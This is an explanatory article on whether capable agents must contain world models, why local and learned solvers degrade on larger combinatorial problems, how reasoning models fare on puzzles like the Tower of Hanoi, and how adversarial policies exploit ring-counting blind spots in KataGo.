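Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
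|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals at the same average failure rate, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

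But each of these agents built a transition model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The procedure recovered that model from the agent's choices alone, which shows that the procedure can find a model when there is one. The experiment did not test whether an agent trained without a model would contain one.

### Agents that need only the next step

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that must reach each goal with their first action. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

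Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. Suppose pushing, pulling and kicking the door all have the same chance of opening it. An agent that always pushes is then perfect whether that chance is 1 percent or 99 percent, so we can't infer the chance from its choice.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the weakness in Conant and Ashby's claim. A constant response, like the pond keeper's, can be enough for immediate control, but it fails once the agent has to coordinate several steps.

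An agent that always has the same goal doesn't necessarily need a model either, even if it has to look far ahead. A Q-learning table can guide a walker down a long corridor to one exit without recording where each step leads. The first theorem applies only to agents that can handle many different goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random, if δ is below 1/2.

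The condition is needed because an agent could simply toss a coin. The chances of success with the green and red buttons always add up to 100 percent, so an agent that presses each half the time succeeds with a probability of 50 percent, whatever k is. That is at least half the best agent's probability of success. An agent can therefore meet the bound for δ = 1/2 on these goals without knowing anything about the door.

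When δ is below 1/2, the agent has to favour the better button whenever the difference between the two is large enough. Researchers can then estimate P from the point where the agent's preference changes. The guarantee is weaker, though, and in the door example the maximum error rises from 0.066 to about 0.109.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can see only part of the state, or none of it. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as it needs to. Wandering works as well as any other method for this, and the robot needs knowledge only to choose the button.

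The proof depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world, so the robot may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

For environments with hidden states, Nayebi proves that the memory of an agent that performs well must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions. Suppose a robot watches someone put a key in one of two identical drawers. To bet correctly an hour later on which drawer holds the key, it must have kept some record of what it saw. The result therefore requires something like a state representation, but only for differences that the agent's goals test. Good performance may not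 be enough to recover the transition probabilities, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations.

Cifuentes's last result greatly simplifies the goals. The door can open exactly 14 times in 50 pushes in more than 900 billion different orders, and the formal goal in the original proof lists each as a separate sequence. Cifuentes offers the agent only two sequences at a time, such as one opening or several failures in a row. For the example door, one opening has a probability of 30 percent, three failures in a row 34 percent, and four failures in a row 24 percent. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, and one opening to four failures. These two choices alone place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

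With more questions of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound of 1/√n. This version again requires an agent that doesn't choose at random, and if the agent isn't perfect, the proof also requires δ to be below 1/2.

### Containing a model without using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. It leaves open whether the agent uses that model, for example to plan. Suppose someone has memorised, for every three towns in a country, whether the first is closer to the second or the third. We could draw a fairly good map from their answers, even if they have never pictured one.

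A bag of heuristics could satisfy the theorem in the same way. The world in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts per goal, k can take 51 values, so 102,000 rules such as "for this door and k = 14, press red" would cover every first action. Another 380 rules could specify which way to go from each state to every other state. An agent with these rules could be perfect at every goal the proof uses, although no single rule contains a probability.

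We could shorten this list by storing only the value of k at which each choice changes. That would leave 2,000 numbers, which amount to a transition model. An agent using the full list and an agent using the shortened one would behave identically, so the theorem cannot distinguish them.

The list of rules would not be enough for an agent that could handle every possible goal. Cifuentes shows that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold an answer for each, and the agent would have to work out its answers. A stored transition model would be an obvious way to do this, but the theorem does not show that it is the only one.

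We would need to look inside the agent to find out which kind it is. If it uses a single record of how easily the door opens, editing that record should change its choice of button across a range of k, and its plans for any other goal involving the door. If it is a bag of heuristics, editing one rule should change only one choice. The teleportation test in the Manhattan network was an intervention of this kind.

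Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their theorem allows for a general agent produced by model-free learning, but implies that such an agent would have picked up the information in a transition model during training. The researchers argue that this removes a key reason for avoiding explicit models, since the agent has to learn how the world works anyway. But trial and error might still be the easiest way to learn it.

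The theorem can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent that has an accurate model but plans poorly may fail at many goals. Its choices will then reveal less than it knows, though probes might still find the model.

### Are real agents good enough for the theorem?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that we should not assume a general agent does well on every goal up to a certain depth, because general agents' abilities are always uneven. They prove that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal will do worse than δ allows on some goal.

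Small weaknesses can compound when a goal requires an agent to repeat a task. If the agent's chance of completing the task once is 95 percent of the best possible, its chance of completing it 14 times in a row is 49 percent of the best possible, and its chance of completing it 90 times in a row is 1 percent of the best possible.

The proof by Lu and colleagues means that, for agents that keep no memory of their progress, we cannot assume one failure rate and then make the model as accurate as we like by increasing the depth. The proof covers only such agents. It does not refute the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which needs only a fixed depth, because the failure may occur at a much greater depth.

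Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. For each transition that passes their test, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

If n is the number of attempts, as in their algorithm, the limit for the door is about 0.023, compared with 0.066 in the original theorem. But the second term does not shrink as n grows, so the original bound is better for very deep goals.

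The test also requires researchers to know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. A transition passes only if that probability is consistent with the agent's choices. Researchers can therefore use the test to audit an agent in a simulator, but not to discover how an unfamiliar world works.

They tried the test in a 625-state maze. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model it had built from random steps.

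Lu and colleagues also show how inferring a model from behaviour alone can go wrong. Suppose a driver always takes a long detour around a bridge because she doesn't know it is open. Her choices would make perfect sense in a world where the bridge is closed, so if we assume she is competent, we will wrongly conclude that it is. Lu and colleagues prove that a false world that makes sense of an agent's choices can be constructed whenever the agent falls far enough short on a set of goals.

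Nayebi relaxes the assumption differently, requiring only a low average failure rate over the test goals. The agent may choose at random and may fail completely on some goals. But the guarantee is looser and covers only the average error over all transitions. With 50 attempts, its general form allows an average error of more than 0.14. This result still helps explain why Richens and colleagues could recover good models from agents that failed some of their goals.

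All these results depend on which goals an agent can handle. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between two states if its goals never depend on the difference. The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes handled only one kind of goal, reaching a given intersection, which counts as a single sub-goal. The first theorem guarantees nothing at that depth, so it is consistent with the finding that the network reliably produced shortest routes with, at best, a poor map.

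## Where do these methods fail as problems grow?

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes the same task about 90 percent of the time. On five-step tasks the two would perform similarly, succeeding 95 and 99.5 percent of the time. Higher accuracy per step only delays the decline, and at 1,000 steps the second agent's success rate also falls to 37 percent.

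The calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole task. That can happen in Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, but it's usually not the case in Manhattan, where the navigating network often recovered from a mix-up within a few moves. If an agent checks each step, catches nine out of ten errors, and retries the steps it catches, only about one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

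The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent has misunderstood a rule, it will break the rule every time, so trying again won't help. And if later steps build on an earlier mistake, the true success rate may be lower than calculated.

Besides long chains, these methods can fail on problems where choices have distant or delayed effects. In a large scheduling or routing problem, each choice restricts others far away, and a choice may look good until the end and then turn out to be wrong.

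### A simple method that beat a network

Suppose a town wants to run as many radio transmitters as possible, but some pairs interfere with each other. We can represent this as a graph, with a node for each transmitter and a link between every two that interfere. A set of nodes with no links between them is an independent set, and the task is to find the largest one. No known algorithm does this quickly on every large graph.

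Suppose five transmitters, A to E, stand in a row and each interferes with its neighbours. The largest independent set is A, C and E. The simplest greedy method picks a transmitter at random, deletes its neighbours and repeats. If it picks B first, it deletes A and C and ends up with only two transmitters. A better version always picks the transmitter with the fewest remaining neighbours. It starts at one end, say A, deletes B, and goes on to find all three.

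In 2022, Martin Schuetz and colleagues proposed a graph neural network for this task. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds, using only that list and those of the node's neighbours. Schuetz and colleagues reported that their network matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables.

*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compared the network's results with those of the better greedy method on random graphs in which every node has the same number of links. The greedy method's sets were 6 percent larger on graphs with five links per node, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster on graphs with a million nodes. The network's solutions didn't get worse as the graphs grew, but they were worse than the greedy method's at every size.

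These graphs were probably not hard. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi point out that other standard methods come close to the estimated maximum on them, and they expect such graphs to become hard only above about 16 links per node. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected in a published reply that greedy methods naturally do well on graphs with few links, and that their own networks had shown the potential to beat greedy methods at colouring denser graphs.

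### Why local algorithms get stuck at half

The network in this dispute used two rounds, so its output for each node depended only on nodes up to two links away. *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (Gamarnik, 2023) explains why better training could not have helped much on large random graphs with many links.

If such a graph has n nodes with d links each, its largest independent set contains about 2n(ln d)/d nodes. When a network runs for a fixed number of rounds R, its decision about a node depends only on the nodes within R links. For large d, as the graph grows, the set it finds is at most about half the maximum size, which the simplest greedy method already reaches. This limit holds for every R, update rule and training method.

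The proof depends on the fact that any two independent sets close to the maximum size share either many of their nodes or few, but never an amount in between. Mathematicians call this the overlap gap property.

To see why the gap stops a local algorithm, suppose the algorithm gives each node a random number and uses the numbers nearby to decide whether the node joins the set. After the first run, we replace the random numbers a few at a time and rerun the algorithm after each change. A new number affects only nodes within R links, so each run gives almost the same set as the one before. But once all the numbers are new, the set has few nodes in common with the original.

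At some point, the overlap with the original must have passed through the forbidden middle range. Two sets close to the maximum size can't overlap by that amount, so at least one of the algorithm's sets must be smaller. On a large graph, its sets are all about the same size, so none of them was close to the maximum. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan used this argument in 2017 to show that local algorithms can't find sets larger than about 85 percent of the maximum. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág lowered the limit to half by comparing more than two sets at once. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) adds that some local algorithms reach half, so the limit can't go lower.

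The argument requires only that an algorithm's output change little when its input changes little. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) describes how researchers have used it to show that several classes of such algorithms fail on many random problems. But *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) reports that fast methods can still solve some problems with the gap. The limit on graph networks also no longer applies if the number of rounds can grow with the graph, as the number of sweeps did in the maze.

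### How far real graphs are from the limit

The limit of one half applies as the number of links per node grows without bound, and real graphs may never get close to it. Umar, Barbier and colleagues ran the better greedy method on random graphs with 100,000 nodes and up to 1,000 links per node on average (*On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms*, 2026). Even on the denser graphs, the sets it found were about 64 percent of the maximum size given by the formula 2n(ln d)/d.

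The true share is probably much higher, because the formula leaves out terms that still matter at these sizes. For 3,000 nodes with an average of 100 links each, it gives a maximum of about 276. A more precise formula by Alan Frieze gives about 203. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) ran KaMIS, a leading conventional solver, on graphs of this size, and it found sets of 201.5 nodes on average. The greedy method found 184, which is 67 percent of the first estimate but 90 percent of the second.

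KaMIS can do better than a local algorithm because it can undo earlier choices. It alternates between greedy selection, a search that removes nodes from the set to make room for others, and rules that shrink the graph.

Wu and colleagues compared it with several learned solvers, each trained on 4,000 graphs of the same size and density as the test graphs. KaMIS ran on a single processor thread, whereas the learned solvers had powerful graphics chips. These are the results for graphs with an average of 30 links per node, as a percentage of the set size that KaMIS found:

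| Nodes | Greedy | LwD (reinforcement learning) | DIFUSCO (diffusion model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 97 | 94 |
| 300 | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 97 | 88 |
| 3,000 | 92 | 96 | 84 |

The greedy method and the learned solvers each had 20 attempts per graph. DIFUSCO, which proposes the whole set at once, does better than the greedy method on the smallest graphs but much worse on the largest. LwD, which adds nodes in stages, stays ahead of the greedy method, but its results also worsen slightly relative to KaMIS on the largest graphs.

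Another learned solver, LTFT, adds one node at a time and never removes any. Wu and colleagues compared the order of its choices with the greedy order and found that, after a large amount of training, it behaved much like the greedy method, which takes the node with the fewest links. On large graphs, its sets were also about the same size as the greedy method's.

The gap is wider on problem sizes a solver wasn't trained on. In *LoRe* (2026), DIFUSCO found sets of 108 nodes in graphs with 5,000 nodes, while KaMIS found sets of 157. At 20,000 nodes, DIFUSCO ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte chip.

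Learned methods don't always do worse on larger problems, though. *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (2026) reports a graph network that found larger sets than pCQO-MIS, another recent solver, by 0.82 nodes on 1,000-node graphs and 2.32 nodes on 2,000-node graphs. But pCQO-MIS is not a strong baseline on large graphs. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, an implementation of the same approach did worse than the greedy method at 10,000 nodes.

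### More rounds for bigger problems

Gamarnik's theorem leaves open whether graph networks would do well if they could use more rounds on larger problems. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026), using satisfiability problems, where the task is to find values for yes-or-no variables that meet a list of conditions. In 4-SAT, each condition involves four variables and forbids one of the 16 combinations of their values.

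Two graph networks ran for two rounds per variable, so a problem with 256 variables got 512 rounds. In a test on one of the networks, this worked much better than a fixed 32 rounds. But both networks still fell behind the best conventional method on hard problems. Of the 4-SAT problems with up to 256 variables that at least one method could solve, the conventional method solved 95 percent, and the networks solved 67 and 48 percent. On 3-SAT, which is easier, the conventional method solved nearly 100 percent, and the networks solved 92 and 84 percent.

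The researchers also estimated how many conditions per variable each method could handle on very large problems. Solutions to 4-SAT exist up to about 9.9 conditions per variable. The best conventional method works up to about 9.8 and the better network up to about 9.1, while the other network starts to fail at 8.1 or earlier.

That conventional method, Focused Metropolis Search, also uses a local rule. It picks a failing condition, tries changing one of its variables, and sometimes accepts a change that makes more conditions fail. It has no model of the whole problem beyond the current values and the list of conditions. Its advantages are that it can undo any choice and runs longer on larger problems. The networks can also revise their numbers in each round. Since both approaches are local, locality can't be the whole reason the networks fail. They may have learned a worse rule, or one that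 suits only problems of the sizes they were trained on.

### Round trips

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. The usual greedy rule is to go to the nearest city not yet visited. This works well until the remaining cities are far apart, and then the salesman must make long journeys to reach them.

Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, trained a network to produce the whole tour in one pass. It gives every city a score for every position in the tour, and a standard algorithm then assigns one city to each position. The researchers trained it to make its tours short, without showing it any good ones. These are the average tour lengths on random maps, as the percentage by which they exceed the shortest possible:

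| Cities | Network | Nearest city | 2-opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 9.2 | 25.9 | 11.7 |
| 500 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 11.3 |

Min and Gomes argue that a lasting lead over the nearest-city rule is evidence that the network has learned something about the tour as a whole. That seems right, since the network receives the distances between all pairs of cities and uses no search. It is also fast, taking about 6 milliseconds per tour at 500 cities when it processes many maps at once on a graphics chip, while the 2-opt method took about 45 seconds on an ordinary processor.

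But the network's excess more than doubles between 100 and 500 cities, while the other two hardly change. The 2-opt method, another local rule that revises earlier choices, beats the network at 500 cities. It repeatedly replaces two links of the tour with two others if this makes the tour shorter. The network's results worsened even though Min and Gomes trained a separate one for each row, with 16 layers for 100 cities and 48 for 500, and used 5 million maps for the largest. An earlier network by other researchers was within 1.5 percent of the shortest tour at 100 cities, but its tours were 80 percent too long at 500.

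### A definition that covers every size

If researchers retrain a network for each problem size, good results at three sizes don't show that it has learned a general method. Davidovich and Ringel propose a stricter standard called algorithmic capture. Their transformers learned to sort but not to find shortest paths.

The researchers choose an error rate, say 5 percent, and train the network on problems up to some size T₀. The network must then reach the same error rate at every larger size T after seeing only C log(T/T₀) further examples, where C is a constant. If 1,000 examples are enough for each doubling, a network trained on inputs of length 100 may use 7,000 more to reach length 12,800. The travelling salesman networks, which needed millions of new examples for each size, would not qualify.

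Davidovich and Ringel allow a few extra examples because even a network with the right method may need adjusting. The attention weights in a transformer add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take weight from the relevant one. If the relevant token gets 100 times as much weight as any other, it receives half of the total attention among 100 irrelevant tokens but only about 1 percent among 10,000. The network then has to learn to focus more sharply, even though its method is the same.

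Experiments alone can't prove capture under this definition, since nobody can test every size. But the definition makes failure easy to recognise, because a network that needs more and more examples as problems grow is learning each size separately. Davidovich and Ringel saw this with both shortest paths and parsing sentences from a formal grammar.

### Written steps and the Tower of Hanoi

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps on a larger problem, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of rounds. Early models gained less from this than people expected. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on many multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on longer numbers, even when its training examples included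 the intermediate steps. The researchers concluded that the models were piecing together fragments of calculations they had seen, and that errors would compound as problems grew.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, do far better at multiplication. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested several of these models on puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as well. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

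The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks. Giving them the algorithm made little difference. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had room for more. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

A sudden collapse is what the arithmetic of long chains would predict even for a very reliable model, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

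| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 |

The puzzle doesn't require planning either. A player can alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. If the direction is chosen according to whether N is odd or even, this local rule gives the shortest solution. A failure at ten disks may therefore show only that a model can't repeat a simple rule a thousand times without a mistake. Knowing the algorithm doesn't prevent mistakes, which would explain why it made little difference.

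### The replies to Apple

Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised three objections. The first was that the list of moves for a large tower exceeds the models' output limit, and that some models had said they were cutting the list short. The lists for the largest towers do exceed the limit. But if a move takes ten tokens, the 1,023 moves for ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The limit can't easily explain a collapse at ten disks, unless the models also used many of their tokens working through the moves beforehand.

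The second objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple researchers counted these cases as failures.

Lawsen's third point was that models could solve a tower of 15 disks if allowed to answer with a program that prints the moves. Several models did so in preliminary tests. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but the computer then produces the 32,767 moves that the original test was about.

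One of Apple's findings holds despite all three objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a tower of five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Neither the number of steps nor the output limit can explain this. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests on both puzzles. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models easily handled more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

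A puzzle's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty, so the success with 100 pairs is less surprising than it sounds. More than five pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and with such a boat, two pairs can cross and one can return, repeating this until everyone is across. Three pairs with a boat for two are harder because there is no such routine.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) kept a small language model's errors from accumulating and solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with all 1,048,575 moves correct. In each call, the system gave the model the current position and the rule, and the model returned a single move. The system requested each move several times and accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes.

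This kind of voting is very effective if errors are independent. Suppose each call is right 99 percent of the time and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the whole tower is solved 34 percent of the time. With a lead of four votes, it is solved 99 percent of the time.

The method resembles the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues, in which a network received only the question and the latest state. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule and divided the task into single moves themselves. Their result shows that a local rule can be repeated a million times. It doesn't show whether a model could work out the rule and the steps for an unfamiliar problem.

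### Tables and bounds

For many problems, the difficulty is in choosing the method as well as carrying it out. For *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), competition programmers wrote more than 3,000 new problems, each calling for one of 27 algorithms. The prompt told the model which algorithm to use. A problem counted as solved if at least one of several answers was right.

Sun and colleagues sorted the algorithms into six categories. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, which scored highest in three of them, solved 92 percent of problems that need only a direct method, such as trying every possibility. It solved 69 percent of the problems that Sun and colleagues call locally optimised and 49 percent of the globally optimised ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89, 63 and 43 percent on the same three kinds of problem.

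Many of the problems in the last group need dynamic programming, in which the solver fills a table with the answers to smaller problems. The shopkeeper does this when working out the fewest coins for every amount up to 6. Sun and colleagues found that models often set up the right table, then stopped partway through to look for a better approach.

The labels "local" and "global" don't separate local problems from global ones very well. The "local" group includes shortest paths and cheapest networks, whose answers depend on the whole graph. DeepSeek solved 78 percent of the former and 69 percent of the latter. It solved only 51 percent of greedy problems, less than on some kinds of dynamic programming. Sun and colleagues also limited answers to 32,000 tokens, which may have lowered scores most where a model had to write out a large table. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their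 scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

A model can write a program instead of filling in the table itself. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three language models write solvers for 100 kinds of problem and ran the solvers on 4,577 examples of different sizes. The models did best when they only described the variables and conditions and left the search to an established solver. GPT-5.3-Codex got 70 percent of the examples right this way, compared with 63 percent when it wrote the whole search itself. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 72 and 61 percent. Most failures were programs that ran out of time.

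Wang and colleagues then asked the models to make their programs efficient as well as correct, and suggested some common tricks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this lowered the share of correct answers with the established solver from 44 to 37 percent. For the two stronger models, the share rose or fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The typical gain in speed was small for all three, and many examples took longer than before.

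Models often gave the solver a limit to narrow its search. If a model sets a limit of 50 kilometres on the shortest route, the solver ignores anything longer, so it misses the correct answer if the shortest route is actually 55 kilometres. On problems where DeepSeek added such limits, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points. For GPT-5.3-Codex, whose limits were more often valid, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Models that wrote their own search sometimes replaced a complete search with a quick approximation, which is harmless only if somebody checks the result.

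Rules that a model invents on small examples may also fail on larger ones. In *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined rules for the travelling-salesman problem. An earlier system had evolved these rules by having a language model propose and combine programs. The tours got further from the optimum as the number of cities grew. Evolving the rules on maps of several sizes helped, but they still did poorly on large maps.

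### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has passed tests that the models in most of these studies failed. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

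ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about half a percent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, the foundation's common set-up for comparing models.

These scores are strong evidence that errors need not overwhelm a long chain of reasoning. If a proof takes 500 steps and any slip is fatal, a success rate of 97.6 percent requires each step to be right 99.995 percent of the time. The model could be that reliable, but more plausibly it corrects many of its mistakes.

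But neither test measures how performance changes with size. The problems come in a fixed set, and nobody can make a Tier 4 problem ten times as long while keeping it otherwise the same. A model could score 97.6 percent and still fail on a graph with 10,000 nodes, just as a network can be almost perfect on mazes twenty squares wide and still fail on larger ones. To find such a limit, researchers would need problems they can enlarge without changing the rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi or the independent set problem. They would also need to allow more time for larger cases and leave out those with no solution.

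The limit may also depend on the harness as well as the model. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long game.

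## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to a strategy that amateurs can use?

Many learned methods get worse as problems grow, but a program can also fail on problems of the size it was trained on. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, can lose on a standard-size board to an opponent that a beginner could beat.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it. The winner is the player whose stones occupy or enclose more of the board.

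A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty points inside it. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties.

A group without two eyes may have to capture the stones around it before it is captured. Suppose a ring of black stones encloses a white group, and more white stones enclose the ring. If the ring has five liberties and the white group inside has seven, White wins this race even if Black moves first. The ring may run around much of the board, so its liberties can be far apart, and a player has to count each of them exactly once. Determining whether the stones form a closed ring is also a global problem, much like the ring puzzles of Abbe and colleagues.

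### An opponent trained to find the weakness

KataGo combines a network with a search. The network gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows possible moves according to the rules of Go and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The size of the search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and with 128 visits it is probably better than any human.

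In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo so that it couldn't adapt, and had the attacker play it repeatedly. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

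The first successful attacker exploited the end of the game. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers stopped this by forbidding early passes and trained a new attacker, which learned to capture rings. These are its results against KataGo with early passes allowed again:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
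|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it had a beginner's rank.

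In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the attacker started building a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded the group with a ring of stones, and from move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, but played elsewhere. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99 percent most of the way through and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

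### A human learns the strategy

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

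For comparison, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He won two, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success. The article describes the deciding game as calm, territorial play and does not mention a ring attack.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and in these games it still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. People have since used ring attacks to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

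### Counting the same liberties twice

KataGo's network is convolutional, so information about a liberty mostly has to travel along a group from point to point. David Wu, KataGo's creator, hypothesizes that the network can't detect when this information has gone all the way round a ring, so it counts the same liberties again.

A simple local rule shows how this could happen. In each round, every stone adds its own liberties to the number it received from its left-hand neighbour and passes the sum to the right. A second set of messages travels left in the same way. In a line of stones, the messages stop growing once the counts from each end have reached the other. Each stone can then add the two messages it receives to its own liberties and get the correct total, provided no two stones share a liberty.

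A ring has no ends, so the counts in the messages keep growing. Suppose a ring of 24 stones has five liberties. After 48 rounds, each message has gone round twice and its count has reached ten, so a stone that adds the messages from both directions gets about 20. With 20 liberties, the ring would easily beat a white group with seven, but with only five it is losing. A program that relied on this count would have no reason to defend the ring.

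The mechanism is probably more complicated, because KataGo's network receives liberty counts as input. If Wu is right, the double counting more likely affects a broader judgement of whether the group is safe.

### Evidence from inside the network

There is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a closed ring in one position and a broken ring in the other. The difference didn't affect which groups could survive or the best next move, and it changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the positions in a pair very differently.

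The researchers then compared the network's activity on such pairs. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on rings. When the researchers changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

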